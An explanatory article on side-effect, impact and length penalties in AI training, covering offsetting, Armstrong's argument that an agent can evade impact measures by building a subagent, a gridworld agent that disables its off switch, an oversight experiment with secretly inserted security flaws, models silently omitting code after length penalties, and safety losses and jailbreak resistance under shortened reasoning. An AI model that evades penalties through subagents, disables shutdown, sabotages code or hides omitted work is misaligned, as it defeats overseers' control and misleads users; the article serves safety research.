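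The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. In another gridworld, a vase moves towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent lifts the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. Agents with no impact penalty scored 0.98 on this task, while those with a discounted version of relative reachability scored 0.

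Turner and colleagues avoid this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent receives one penalty, when it lifts the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, even if it will break when it reaches the end. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate the agent doing nothing after the action and compare the result with a simulation in which it never acted.

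Some offsetting is desirable. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind may then knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent for the future breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. An alternative is to use the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it won't undo the task. Lindner and colleagues object that continuing to reward the agent after it has finished gives it a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

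A resource penalty doesn't produce the conveyor-belt behaviour, because returning the vase to the belt uses more steps and recovers none of those already spent. But the penalty also discourages closing the door, for the same reason.

### Idleness, chaos and measuring the wrong thing

Inaction is a poor baseline where doing nothing is dangerous. An agent driving along a winding road would crash if it stopped acting at any moment. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would need a different safe default for every task.

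Resource penalties have a version of this problem. They are always lowest when the agent uses nothing, whether or not that is safe. A driving agent, for example, uses less on each section of road if it doesn't steer. Only the task reward keeps the agent working. *RLVP* (2026), which trains agents with penalties alongside a reward for the outcome, also tested a penalty alone. Task success fell to zero in every training run without the reward, a result the paper calls the "inaction trap".

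Chaotic environments are a problem for impact penalties in particular. Small actions can change the weather months later, so almost anything an agent does takes the world far from the baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an extreme example in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would be a tiny effect by comparison. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem is worse for a more capable agent, because it foresees more of these consequences. It then either does nothing or, at a lower λ, has too little reason to avoid real harm. Resource penalties have an advantage here, because an agent's token count doesn't depend on what later happens to the weather.

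Both kinds of penalty can measure the wrong quantity. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant run by an AI system that is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because the toxic reaction still incurs the smaller penalty, until λ is so high that the system shuts the plant down.

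Another approach is to list the changes an agent may make and count any other change as a violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests language models this way on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. They also did so in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, which a check for success alone would have missed. When a request was ambiguous, the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs, even though they were instructed to ask. With ambiguous tasks excluded, 4.1% of successful runs included unauthorized changes. The test checks whether changes were permitted, not whether they were harmful, and somebody has to write the list for each task. However, it doesn't require simulating what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

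### Setting the weight

In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. Finishing therefore incurs a penalty of λ against a reward of 1, for a net of 1 − λ. The agent never finishes if λ is above 1, and side effects return when λ is small. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very narrow, so a designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in fixed steps may go straight from an idle agent to an unsafe one. Krakovna and colleagues chose their weights by searching for the best score on a measure that already included the side effect, which a designer can't do for unforeseen harm.

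Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent works. Their penalty resembles attainable utility preservation, but it uses reviewers' scores in place of auxiliary goals and measures how far these differ from the scores of a safe default action. After each decision the weight changes by

η × (loss − α)

where loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. The changes balance when one action in twenty is harmful, which is the target.

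Overman and Bayati tried this on 300 real software problems. An agent wrote a long, a medium and a short attempt at each repair, and about half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the long one. Always choosing the long attempt solved 29.0% of the problems and let through a flaw in 55.0%. With a target flaw rate of 5%, the method let through a flaw in 5.0% but solved only 14.3%, compared with 12.0% for always choosing the short attempt. The trade-off was better in a text adventure game, where a target of 15% cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. The short attempt in the software test was safe by design, so the result isn't evidence that brief work is safer in general. They also say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which are the harms a safety margin is meant to prevent.

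The same adjustment would not fix a resource penalty. It works for effect penalties because a large enough λ always returns the agent to a harmless default. In the database example, raising λ after each botched migration would only widen the lead of Plan B, which skips the check, over Plan A. Once λ passed about 16.7, the agent would stop migrating records.

### The agent that stands still

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that an agent could avoid a penalty on its effects by building a subagent, even if the designer has found a good measure, baseline and weight. An agent can avoid a penalty on its own computation in much the same way, by delegating the work.

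Armstrong's example is a gridworld with two buttons. The agent earns its reward the first time any robot steps on the blue button. The red button represents a power the designers don't want the agent to gain, so the agent is penalized if it becomes better able to have a robot step on it. The agent starts eight squares from red. With an illustrative discount of 10% per step, its ability to reach red is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The short corridor to blue passes right beside the red button, which raises that ability to 0.9 and incurs a penalty of 0.47λ. A long corridor stays at least eight squares from red and incurs no penalty, but takes more time.

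The agent instead assembles a second robot from parts lying nearby and sends it down the short corridor. This subagent passes within one square of red and presses blue. The agent itself is still eight squares from red, so its ability is still 0.43 and it receives no penalty. The formula measures only what this particular agent could do, which is why Naiff and Goel, following Armstrong, call such measures indexical.

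The agent has to give up some control for this to work. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south!", the agent could have red pressed in one step, and its measured ability would rise. So it builds a subagent that won't take that order. The designers can't easily add the subagent's own abilities to the formula either. Armstrong imagines replacing the subagent with a boulder rolling past the red button. Measuring the boulder's abilities would require knowing what would happen if it decided to turn south, and that question has no clear answer. Much the same is true of a machine with a fixed program.

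The subagent's freedom depends on the baseline. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing receives no penalty, whatever else happens. Once the subagent exists, the agent can stand still forever, so only building the subagent could be penalized. Armstrong avoids that penalty too by programming the subagent to wait two turns before acting freely. During those turns the agent could still walk to red as quickly as before, so its measured ability never changes.

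Some restrictions on the subagent remain under the original inaction baseline. The red button works only once, so if the subagent pressed it, the agent would lose all ability to have it pressed, and a penalty that counts losses would count this one. So the subagent may have the power to press the button, but it must not press it.

| What the agent pays for | Stepwise inaction baseline, no rollouts | Inaction baseline |
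|---|---|---|
| Gains in its own ability | Subagent escapes | Subagent escapes, with some restrictions |
| Losses of its own ability, as in relative reachability | Subagent escapes | Penalty holds |
| Any change, as in attainable utility preservation | Subagent escapes | Subagent can escape in some cases, under tighter restrictions |

The middle row holds under the inaction baseline because a subagent does not help an agent become weaker without incurring a penalty. If the agent gives the only set of legs to the subagent, it can no longer reach red, and it incurs a penalty for that loss unless the subagent will carry out its orders. Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine the spirit of attainable utility preservation, which was meant to limit power, much more than they undermine the spirit of relative reachability, which was meant to preserve options. A third kind of measure tracks a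 very large number of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. It is not indexical, so a change counts whether the agent or its subagent causes it.

The agent might be able to exploit the loophole even without a second robot. If it could lock its own wheels so that it couldn't turn while moving, it could roll straight past the red button without being able to press it. Armstrong argues more generally that an agent can evade any penalty on what it could do later by restricting its own future actions.

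### Replies to the subagent argument

Krakovna replied that inaction rollouts would penalize the agent for creating a subagent. The designer simulates what happens if the agent does nothing after building the subagent. In that simulation the subagent changes the world, and the penalty reflects those changes. The designer does not need to define a subagent, only to compare the result with the state before construction.

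In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong answered that a penalty for building the subagent deters the agent only if it exceeds the penalty for doing the job any other way. Suppose a job takes twenty actions with a penalty of 0.1 each, 2 in total. If creating a subagent carries a penalty of 1.5 and nothing afterwards is penalized, the agent still builds it. A designer who wants any work done must set λ low enough to allow the twenty actions, and that allows the subagent as well. Krakovna agreed that creating a subagent in effect switches the agent from the stepwise baseline to the inaction baseline, which can benefit the agent because rollouts may repeatedly penalize ordinary corrections, such as turning the wheel on a winding road. She regarded this as a general flaw in rollouts that needs fixing, but her reply shows only that creating a subagent is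 penalized, not that the penalty is large enough to prevent it.

In 2020 Turner proposed changing the penalty to measure only gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. Auxiliary goals and losses would no longer count. Turner argued that an agent seeks power in order to do better at its own goal, so penalizing that improvement would remove its motive to build a powerful subagent. The new version also did better in a gridworld with an off switch. The agent disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less under the original penalty, but only when λ was 0.125 or less under the new one.

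This version closes the loophole in the choice of auxiliary goals but leaves one in the baseline, which depends on timing. Suppose the subagent takes ten turns to build. The agent programs it to hold the agent back for one turn if construction finishes on time, and to start work at once if construction finishes a turn late. The goal then does equally well whether the agent keeps building or pauses, so building never counts as a gain. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty. Turner listed this as an unsolved problem but expected that a better way of measuring inaction might remove it.

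A more recent approach regulates the subagent directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five objectives so that each outweighs those below it: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact (by a form of attainable utility preservation) and doing the task. Any subagents must also accept shutdown. The paper proves a bound on the chance of a safety violation that extends to agents that create others, even when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. This gives people a way to stop a subagent that the impact measure has missed, but the measure still doesn't count what the subagent does before anyone stops it.

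The argument is still theoretical on both sides. The gridworlds of Turner and Krakovna contained crates, vases and off switches, but no parts that an agent could use to build a robot. Armstrong's examples show that the loopholes exist, but not how often a trained agent would find one.

### Using resources and gaining the power to obtain them

A compute penalty doesn't count idle processors, so an agent that rents some on Monday and runs a calculation on them on Friday is penalized only on Friday. Attainable utility preservation instead penalizes the agent on Monday for renting them, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats as a gain in power. It adds little penalty on Friday if the calculation changes nothing outside the machines.

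The two penalties overlap for resources that run out. An agent that spends its budget or drains its battery is less able to pursue other goals, and attainable utility preservation penalizes that loss like any other change. Turner's 2020 version penalizes only gains, so the agent could use up everything it already had without penalty. A designer who used that version and also wanted to limit resource use would need a separate penalty for it. As with the vase, the penalty for gaining power would then have to outweigh any reduction in the resource penalty that the agent got by gaining it.

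## What cost penalties do to the way trained models work

Researchers can test how trained agents respond to a resource penalty by studying language models, because some developers already train them with one. A reasoning model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, and much of that text can be wasted. One such model filled more than a page when researchers asked it to add 1 and 1. Every token costs money and takes time, so some developers use a length penalty, which lowers the model's score as it generates more tokens. *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its reasoning model, describes a penalty that begins as an answer nears the maximum length.

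### How the penalty enters training

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, score each answer with the formula

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty weight α is between 0 and 1. The variable z is the answer's length minus the average length of the model's correct answers to the same question, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of those answers' lengths. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, giving about 0.27 when z is −1 and about 0.73 when z is 1. A correct answer therefore scores between 1 − α and 1, and even the longest one scores higher than a wrong answer.

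For example, a model might answer one question three times, giving correct answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens and a wrong answer of 500. The correct answers average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, so their z values are −1 and 1. The table uses α = 0.4 and includes a plain per-token penalty for comparison.

| Answer | Tokens | Score with the penalty on correct answers only | Score with a charge of 0.5 per 1,000 tokens |
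|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Long, correct | 3,000 | 0.71 | −0.50 |
| Wrong | 500 | 0 | −0.25 |

Training then compares each answer's score with the average of the others. When the penalty applies only to correct answers, the short correct answer scores 0.54 above that average, the long one 0.26 above, and the wrong one 0.80 below. Both correct answers become more likely, and the short one gains more.

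On an easier question, the model might produce only the two correct answers. The short one is 0.18 ahead and the long one 0.18 behind, so training makes the long one less likely. The pressure to be brief is therefore strongest where the model already succeeds. This fits Arora and Zanette's measurements. Compared with a model trained the same way without a penalty, their model trained with α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on primary-school maths problems and 22% fewer on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition.

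But the formula never stops favoring shorter answers, because it scores each answer's length against the average. If the two correct answers had 2,990 and 3,000 tokens, they would still score 0.89 and 0.71.

### When giving up pays

The last column of the table shows how a penalty on every token can backfire. The short wrong answer scores higher than the long correct one, and no answer over 2,000 tokens can score above zero, even if it is certain to be right. Lowering the penalty to 0.1 per 1,000 tokens only moves the problem to harder questions. An 8,000-token attempt then loses 0.8, so the model does better to write nothing unless its chance of success is above 80%. Under Arora and Zanette's formula, any attempt with some chance of success is better than giving up, because failures aren't penalized.

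*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) makes a more general argument against a fixed penalty per token. It assumes that accuracy rises with length and then levels off. A model that maximizes accuracy minus λ times length will stop when one more token adds only λ to its accuracy, which happens before accuracy levels off. Any λ above zero therefore sacrifices some accuracy. This may be sensible when the last fraction of a point isn't worth the extra tokens, but the same λ applies to questions where a mistake hardly matters and questions where it matters a lot.

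Some penalties fall between these two designs. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 was trained with a scoring formula that subtracts up to α/2 for a long wrong answer and nothing for a short one. Correct answers still always score higher, but a model that can't solve a problem learns to keep its wrong answers short. *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared this formula with several others. It did best when answers were limited to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy stagnated or collapsed when the limit was 32,000. Someone who tested only the short limit would have chosen the formula that did the most damage at the long one.

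*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) does not penalize wrong answers for their length, but it scores an answer that exceeds the maximum length below a wrong one, because about 10% of the model's outputs were abnormally long and repetitive. As a result, a model nearing the limit does better to submit a bad guess than to keep working.

A target length can create the same incentive by accident. With a target of 4,000 tokens and a penalty proportional to the answer's length minus the target, a 400-token answer gets a bonus of 0.9λ, even if it is wrong. *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by penalizing only tokens above the target. It also stops scores from falling below −1, which a wrong answer already gets, so in effect the penalty lowers the scores of correct answers only.

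Penalizing correct answers alone works only if wrong answers stay in the comparison. Wu and colleagues left wrong answers out of training instead of scoring them zero. Training then favored short correct answers over long correct ones and never marked a short answer down for being wrong. After about 400 training steps, the model's outputs shrank abruptly and it stopped reasoning. In the worked example, the same change would remove the wrong answer that came out 0.80 behind, which was the strongest signal in the group.

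Even the safer formula can give a less accurate method a higher average score. Suppose a model can work carefully and be right 90% of the time, or work quickly and be right 72% of the time, and that long and short correct answers score the same as in the table. The careful method averages 0.637 and the quick one 0.642, so training favours the quick one. Under this formula the model doesn't learn to give up, but it can still learn to skip a check that would catch nearly two-thirds of its errors.

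### Tokens saved and accuracy lost

Arora and Zanette trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating the larger model DeepSeek-R1. On a standard set of maths problems, a penalty weight of α = 0.1 cut the 7-billion-parameter model's answers from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 1%. On AIME problems, α = 0.2 cut its answers from 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by 2%. The strongest setting, α = 0.4, shortened answers so fast that accuracy fell further.

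Caps on answer length have produced larger cuts. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives no reward to an answer that runs past 4,000 tokens. It argues that earlier losses of accuracy came from poor training methods, not from the penalty itself. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a cap, and tightens it in rounds from 4,000 tokens to 2,000. Li and colleagues instead set a target for average length and adjust the penalty weight λ during training, raising it while answers are too long and lowering it once they are short enough. The designer can then choose a length without having to guess a value for λ.

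| Starting model | Method | Average tokens | Change in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | Liu and colleagues | 10,499 to 2,466 | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | Hou and colleagues | 10,355 to 3,574 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | Li and colleagues | 15,727 to 5,873 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | Liu and colleagues | 7,747 to 2,405 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron, 8B | Liu and colleagues | 5,996 to 2,735 | 0.0 |
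| Qwen3 Thinking, 4B | Li and colleagues, target of 12,000 | 19,553 to 14,428 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, 4B | Li and colleagues, target of 8,000 | 19,553 to 12,042 | −5.5 |
| QwQ, 32B | Hou and colleagues | 8,763 to 4,494 | −3.2 |

The groups used different sets of maths problems, so the rows do not rank the methods. But the models that gained accuracy were all distilled, meaning they had learned by imitation and had little or no reinforcement learning of their own. Part of their gain probably comes from the extra training. Hou and colleagues also tested a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 63.2%. Arora and Zanette likewise found that answers became somewhat shorter even at α = 0. *LEASH*'s headline figure of 60% shorter answers applies only to the distilled model. For the stronger Qwen3 model,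 shortening answers by 26% lowered accuracy by 1 point, and shortening them by 38% lowered it by 5.5 points.

Accuracy on the hardest problems can also fall while the average stays the same. The Nemotron model improved slightly on three tests, but its AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to public training problems that are too easy for such a strong model. They recovered the lost accuracy by applying only the largest training changes to the original model, and answers were still 46% shorter. Wu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model whose average AIME accuracy stayed at 60.8%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 83.3% to 76.7%. This drop amounts to two problems out of 30, so it may be due to chance.

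Much of the text that training removed was of little use. On AIME problems, Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model cut its failed attempts from 736 steps to 131, and its successful ones from 245 to 108. Shorter answers also free up computing power for more attempts. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model took an average of 59 seconds to produce one answer, while the trained version produced 128 in 52 seconds. At least one of the 128 was right on 80% of problems, although a person or program still has to identify the right one.

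Li and colleagues counted phrases such as "double-check" and "wait" in their 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning. These fell from 9.4 per answer to 3.7, while average length fell from 16,900 tokens to 6,200, so the rate per thousand tokens barely changed. The model rechecked its work less often in total, but the penalty didn't reduce checking disproportionately.

### How training adapts and how it collapses

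Wu and colleagues used about 200,000 hours of processor time to study how models change during this kind of training, and found two stages. In the first, length adaptation, average output length fell quickly from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000 and the outputs became less varied. In the second, reasoning refinement, length stayed about the same while accuracy improved or recovered. A developer who stops after the first stage may therefore see a drop in accuracy that more training would have reversed.

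The second stage doesn't always happen. When Wu and colleagues trained only on problems that the model solved at most half the time, its answers shrank too early and its accuracy fell sharply. Correct answers were rare, so the model learned mostly from the length penalty. In the examples they examined, it had stopped double-checking its work. Training only on easier problems avoided the collapse and gave similar results on hard ones. Answers also became shorter in programming, although the training covered only maths.

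The timing of the penalty matters for a similar reason. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) applies the same length penalty to a model after 5,000 and after 50,000 rounds of initial training. The 50,000-round model became fast and accurate, but training failed on the 5,000-round model because it had not yet learned to solve the problems in medium-length answers. Arora and Zanette's proof that their penalty preserves accuracy covers only an idealized model that can learn to produce a correct answer to every question.

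A common step in reinforcement learning can also cancel the effect of the designer's choice of α. Many training programs divide the differences in score within each group of answers by their standard deviation. With two correct answers and no wrong ones, this turns the differences into +1 and −1, whether α is 0.4 or 0.01. Arora and Zanette show that α also has no effect in larger groups when all the answers are correct and their scores are evenly spread. When they tried this step, length and accuracy both fell sharply. Liu and colleagues instead divide by the spread across a whole batch of questions, which made their training more stable.

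Developers have added other safeguards. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one method that switches the penalty off when accuracy drops, and another that limits the reward for shortening in order to prevent "length collapse" early in training. Both rely on a test of accuracy, so they can only protect abilities that the test covers.

### Charges for steps and energy

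The same arithmetic applies to the maze robot from earlier, which earns one point for escaping and loses one for each step. Suppose the maze also has a pit that ends the run and loses the robot 20 points. The robot should keep looking for the exit if it expects to need 15 more steps, but jump into the pit if it expects to need 200. Early in training, the robot wanders more or less at random, so it may learn to jump before it learns the way out. Making the penalty for the pit larger than the total penalty for a full run of steps removes the incentive to jump, and so does a smaller penalty per step.

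An energy penalty can instead teach a robot to stand still. Suppose a walking robot earns one point per metre and loses 0.2 points per unit of energy. If its first, clumsy gait uses 10 units per metre, it loses a net point for each metre it walks, so it scores better by standing still. A smooth gait that uses 2 units per metre would earn a net 0.6 points per metre, and the same penalty would favour it over a jerky gait that covered the same distance. The penalty improves movement only if the robot discovers the smooth gait. Introducing the penalty after the robot can walk would avoid this problem, much as the length penalty worked on the later version of the language model but failed on the earlier one.

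These numbers are invented, but the failure resembles the "inaction trap" in *RLVP*, where agents trained with penalties alone stopped completing tasks.

### Charging for tool calls

Leaving out a penalty for extra tool calls can be worse than including one. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with tools such as a molecular-weight calculator. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average. When the reward counted only how many of the needed calls the model made, with no penalty for extra ones, the model made 18.33 calls per question, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes it used up its allowance without answering.

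Dariani and colleagues then changed the reward so that unneeded calls lowered it. The average fell to between 3.06 and 3.16 calls, depending on the version, and no episode ran out of calls. The share of needed calls that the model made also fell slightly, from 98% to 90% under the version the researchers adopted. The original failure came partly from an incomplete description of the task, since the first reward never checked whether the model gave an answer, but penalizing extra calls still fixed it.

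The effect of a penalty may also depend on how much exploration it allows. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) let the model make some extra tool calls without penalty. A task that needed four calls had a budget of six, and the penalty started with the seventh. The paper compared this with no penalty and with a budget equal to the number of calls needed, testing each trained model on three sets of tool-use tasks.

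| Penalty in training | Multi-step function calls | Customer service | General tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Flat budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| Budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

The flat budget did worse than no penalty on two of the three tests. Abdelaziz and colleagues say this is because it penalizes legitimate calls that gather information on complex tasks. The evidence is suggestive at best, because changing the model that generated the training examples moved the first score by 6.4 points. The result agrees with *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, where halving the target for tool use lowered accuracy. Both the chemistry reward and the slack budget depend on someone knowing how many calls a task needs, which is easy for training examples but hard for new tasks.

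### Shortcuts outside the training task

Maths scores can't show how a length penalty affects tasks the model wasn't trained on. In early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on maths problems using Arora and Zanette's formula, then tested it on other tasks. One was to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained a single error, "independant".

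The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty at α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its failures, it chose at the start to check whole paragraphs at once, then reported no mistakes. The penalty had changed the model's method, which trimming filler alone would not do. The drop is based on about 100 attempts per model, so chance could explain it, but this is fairly unlikely. Prompting the model to go step by step brought back the word-by-word method, which suggests that the model could still use it but no longer did so by default.

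The researchers also asked their most compressed version of the model, which they had trained further at α = 0.6, to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. Its success rate fell sharply on two of the tasks. The model moved the function correctly and copied the code before its old position, but often left out everything after it, none of which needed changes. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part did need an edit, the model's performance recovered completely.

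They concluded that the model still did the essential part of the job and skipped only the copying. This suggests it understood the task, but a user who replaced a file with the model's output would delete working code, and one who noticed the omission would have to restore the missing parts by hand. The model's reasoning gave no sign that it had left anything out.

The researchers considered none of the side effects they found very concerning. They saw some changes in their other tests, which included refusals and faithfulness, but across 100 ordinary chat requests they found no clear difference in made-up facts, confusion, tone or the amount of information given. They had only small models to work with, and couldn't shorten outputs below about 15% of the original length without damaging the model's abilities. In the α = 0.4 run that produced the spelling shortcut, accuracy on AIME problems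 held steady, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen nothing wrong.

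## Whether cheaper reasoning weakens a model's safeguards

Some of the reasoning that a length penalty removes might protect people on requests unrelated to maths. When asked for help with something dangerous, a model may write a few sentences about who could get hurt before it refuses. Such reasoning doesn't increase the reward on maths problems, so training on maths with a length penalty does nothing to preserve it. If the model's refusals depend on this reasoning, removing it also makes the model less safe.

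### Six ways to shorten reasoning

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared each model with shortened reasoning to its own starting model, using the same prompts, settings and judges, because starting models from different families differ too much in ability to compare directly.

They used four tests. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, and an automatic judge classifies each response as safe or unsafe. The judge's ratings matched human ratings for 90% of a sample of 513 responses. AgentHarm measures how often a model completes harmful tasks that require several steps and tools, so a lower score is better. FaithEval contains questions that the supplied text can't answer and measures how often the model responds that the answer is missing. MMLU-ProX tests knowledge in 29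 languages.

The six main methods shorten reasoning in different ways. L1 uses reinforcement learning to control the length of the reasoning trace. One version aims for a set length, and another treats that length as a maximum. Thinkless trains a model to decide when to reason at length. VeriThinker trains a model to check solutions, TokenSkip drops tokens from the trace, and a fifth method adds "Be concise." to the instructions. The sixth, which Zeng and colleagues built, trains on pairs of answers in which the better one is also shorter. They tried most of these methods on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

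| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses (%) | Harmful agent tasks completed (%) | Truthful on unanswerable questions (%) | Multilingual accuracy (%) | Tokens per harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 55.5 | 75.8 | 65.9 | 682 |
| L1, set length | 58.8 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 68.2 | 553 |
| L1, maximum length | 58.0 | 61.3 | 76.2 | 67.2 | 505 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 54.3 | 75.0 | 60.3 | 500 |
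| "Be concise." | 63.0 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 | 880 |
| Paired answers | 65.0 | 55.4 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 648 |

L1 is the closest of these to a length penalty, and it did the most damage to safety. The ten-point drop means about 40 more of the 400 harmful requests got an unsafe response, too many to be due to chance. The rise in completed agent tasks is weaker evidence, since that test has only 176 tasks. The same model became more truthful and better at multilingual questions, so a developer who checked only those two scores would have thought the training had succeeded.

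Training a smaller model, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR, with L1 reduced truthfulness more than safety. Truthfulness on unanswerable questions fell from 51.0% to 34.6%, while safe responses fell only from 21.5% to 20.3%. The model already responded unsafely to nearly four in five harmful requests, so its safety rate had little room to fall. Its traces also shrank much more on the unanswerable questions, from 1,125 tokens to 395, than on the harmful requests, from 655 to 643. But Qwen3-8B's answers to unanswerable questions improved even though its traces there shrank by 29%, so shorter reasoning may not by itself explain DeepScaleR's loss of truthfulness.

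### How one score can hide a loss

To compare models that start from different levels, Zeng and colleagues calculate an efficiency score for each test:

E = (new score / original score)² × √(original length / new length)

A score of 1 means the shortened model matches the original overall. Squaring the quality ratio gives a loss of quality more weight, and taking the square root of the length ratio gives a saving in length less weight. For L1 with a set length on Qwen3-8B, the score for safe responses is (58.8/68.8)² × √(682/553), or 0.81. The same model scores 1.39 for multilingual accuracy and 1.29 for truthfulness. The three scores average 1.16, which looks like a clear improvement even though the model has become less safe. Zeng and colleagues therefore report each score separately.

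Separate scores can still hide a loss, because the formula lets shorter reasoning offset unsafe responses. After the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ was fine-tuned for shorter reasoning, its rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 64.2% to 54.2%. Its traces were also about half as long, so its efficiency score for safety was 1.02, a small net benefit. With these exponents, halving the trace length offsets the loss of 16% of a model's safe responses. The exponents serve the same purpose as the penalty weight λ, and a developer who wouldn't accept that trade should check the raw percentages.

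### Shorter reasoning with smaller losses

Zeng and colleagues offer the paired-answer method as evidence that shortening reasoning need not do this much harm. They took two general collections of ranked answers and kept only the pairs in which the better answer was also shorter. On Qwen3-8B, the method cut reasoning length by 19.3% on two sets of maths problems and barely changed accuracy. The rate of safe responses fell by 3.8 points, which could be chance, and the other three scores stayed within a point of their original values.

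The same training raised the share of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2% in a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and it shortened the model's reasoning traces on harmful requests from 1,378 tokens to 376. In a 7-billion-parameter model that had also learned from R1, the share of safe responses rose from 30.5% to 34.8%.

Zeng and colleagues call this training "alignment-aware", but the pairs reflected general quality rather than safety specifically. Its smaller losses on Qwen3-8B may also be partly because it shortened the model's traces less. On harmful requests, that model's traces shrank by only 5%, compared with 19% for L1, and on two sets of hard AIME problems they grew slightly. Mild shortening can't explain the result for the DeepSeek-trained model, whose traces shrank by 73% as its safety improved. But Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the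 improvement came from the choice of pairs or from the training method.

In the earlier length-penalty experiment with Qwen3-4B, the researchers' tests of refusals also raised no great concern.

### When more reasoning resists attack

Other researchers have tested more directly whether reasoning works as a safety margin, by varying how much a model reasons without changing its weights. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and measured how often attackers could make them break a rule or give a wrong answer. When the rule was clear, more reasoning usually lowered the attackers' success rate, in many cases almost to zero. The models had not been specifically trained to resist these attacks.

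Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people try to get forbidden content out of o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

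More reasoning did not help where the model's policy was vague, because thinking longer about an unclear policy doesn't settle what it should say. When requests asked for information with both harmful and innocent uses, attackers could usually find a wording that the policy did not clearly forbid.

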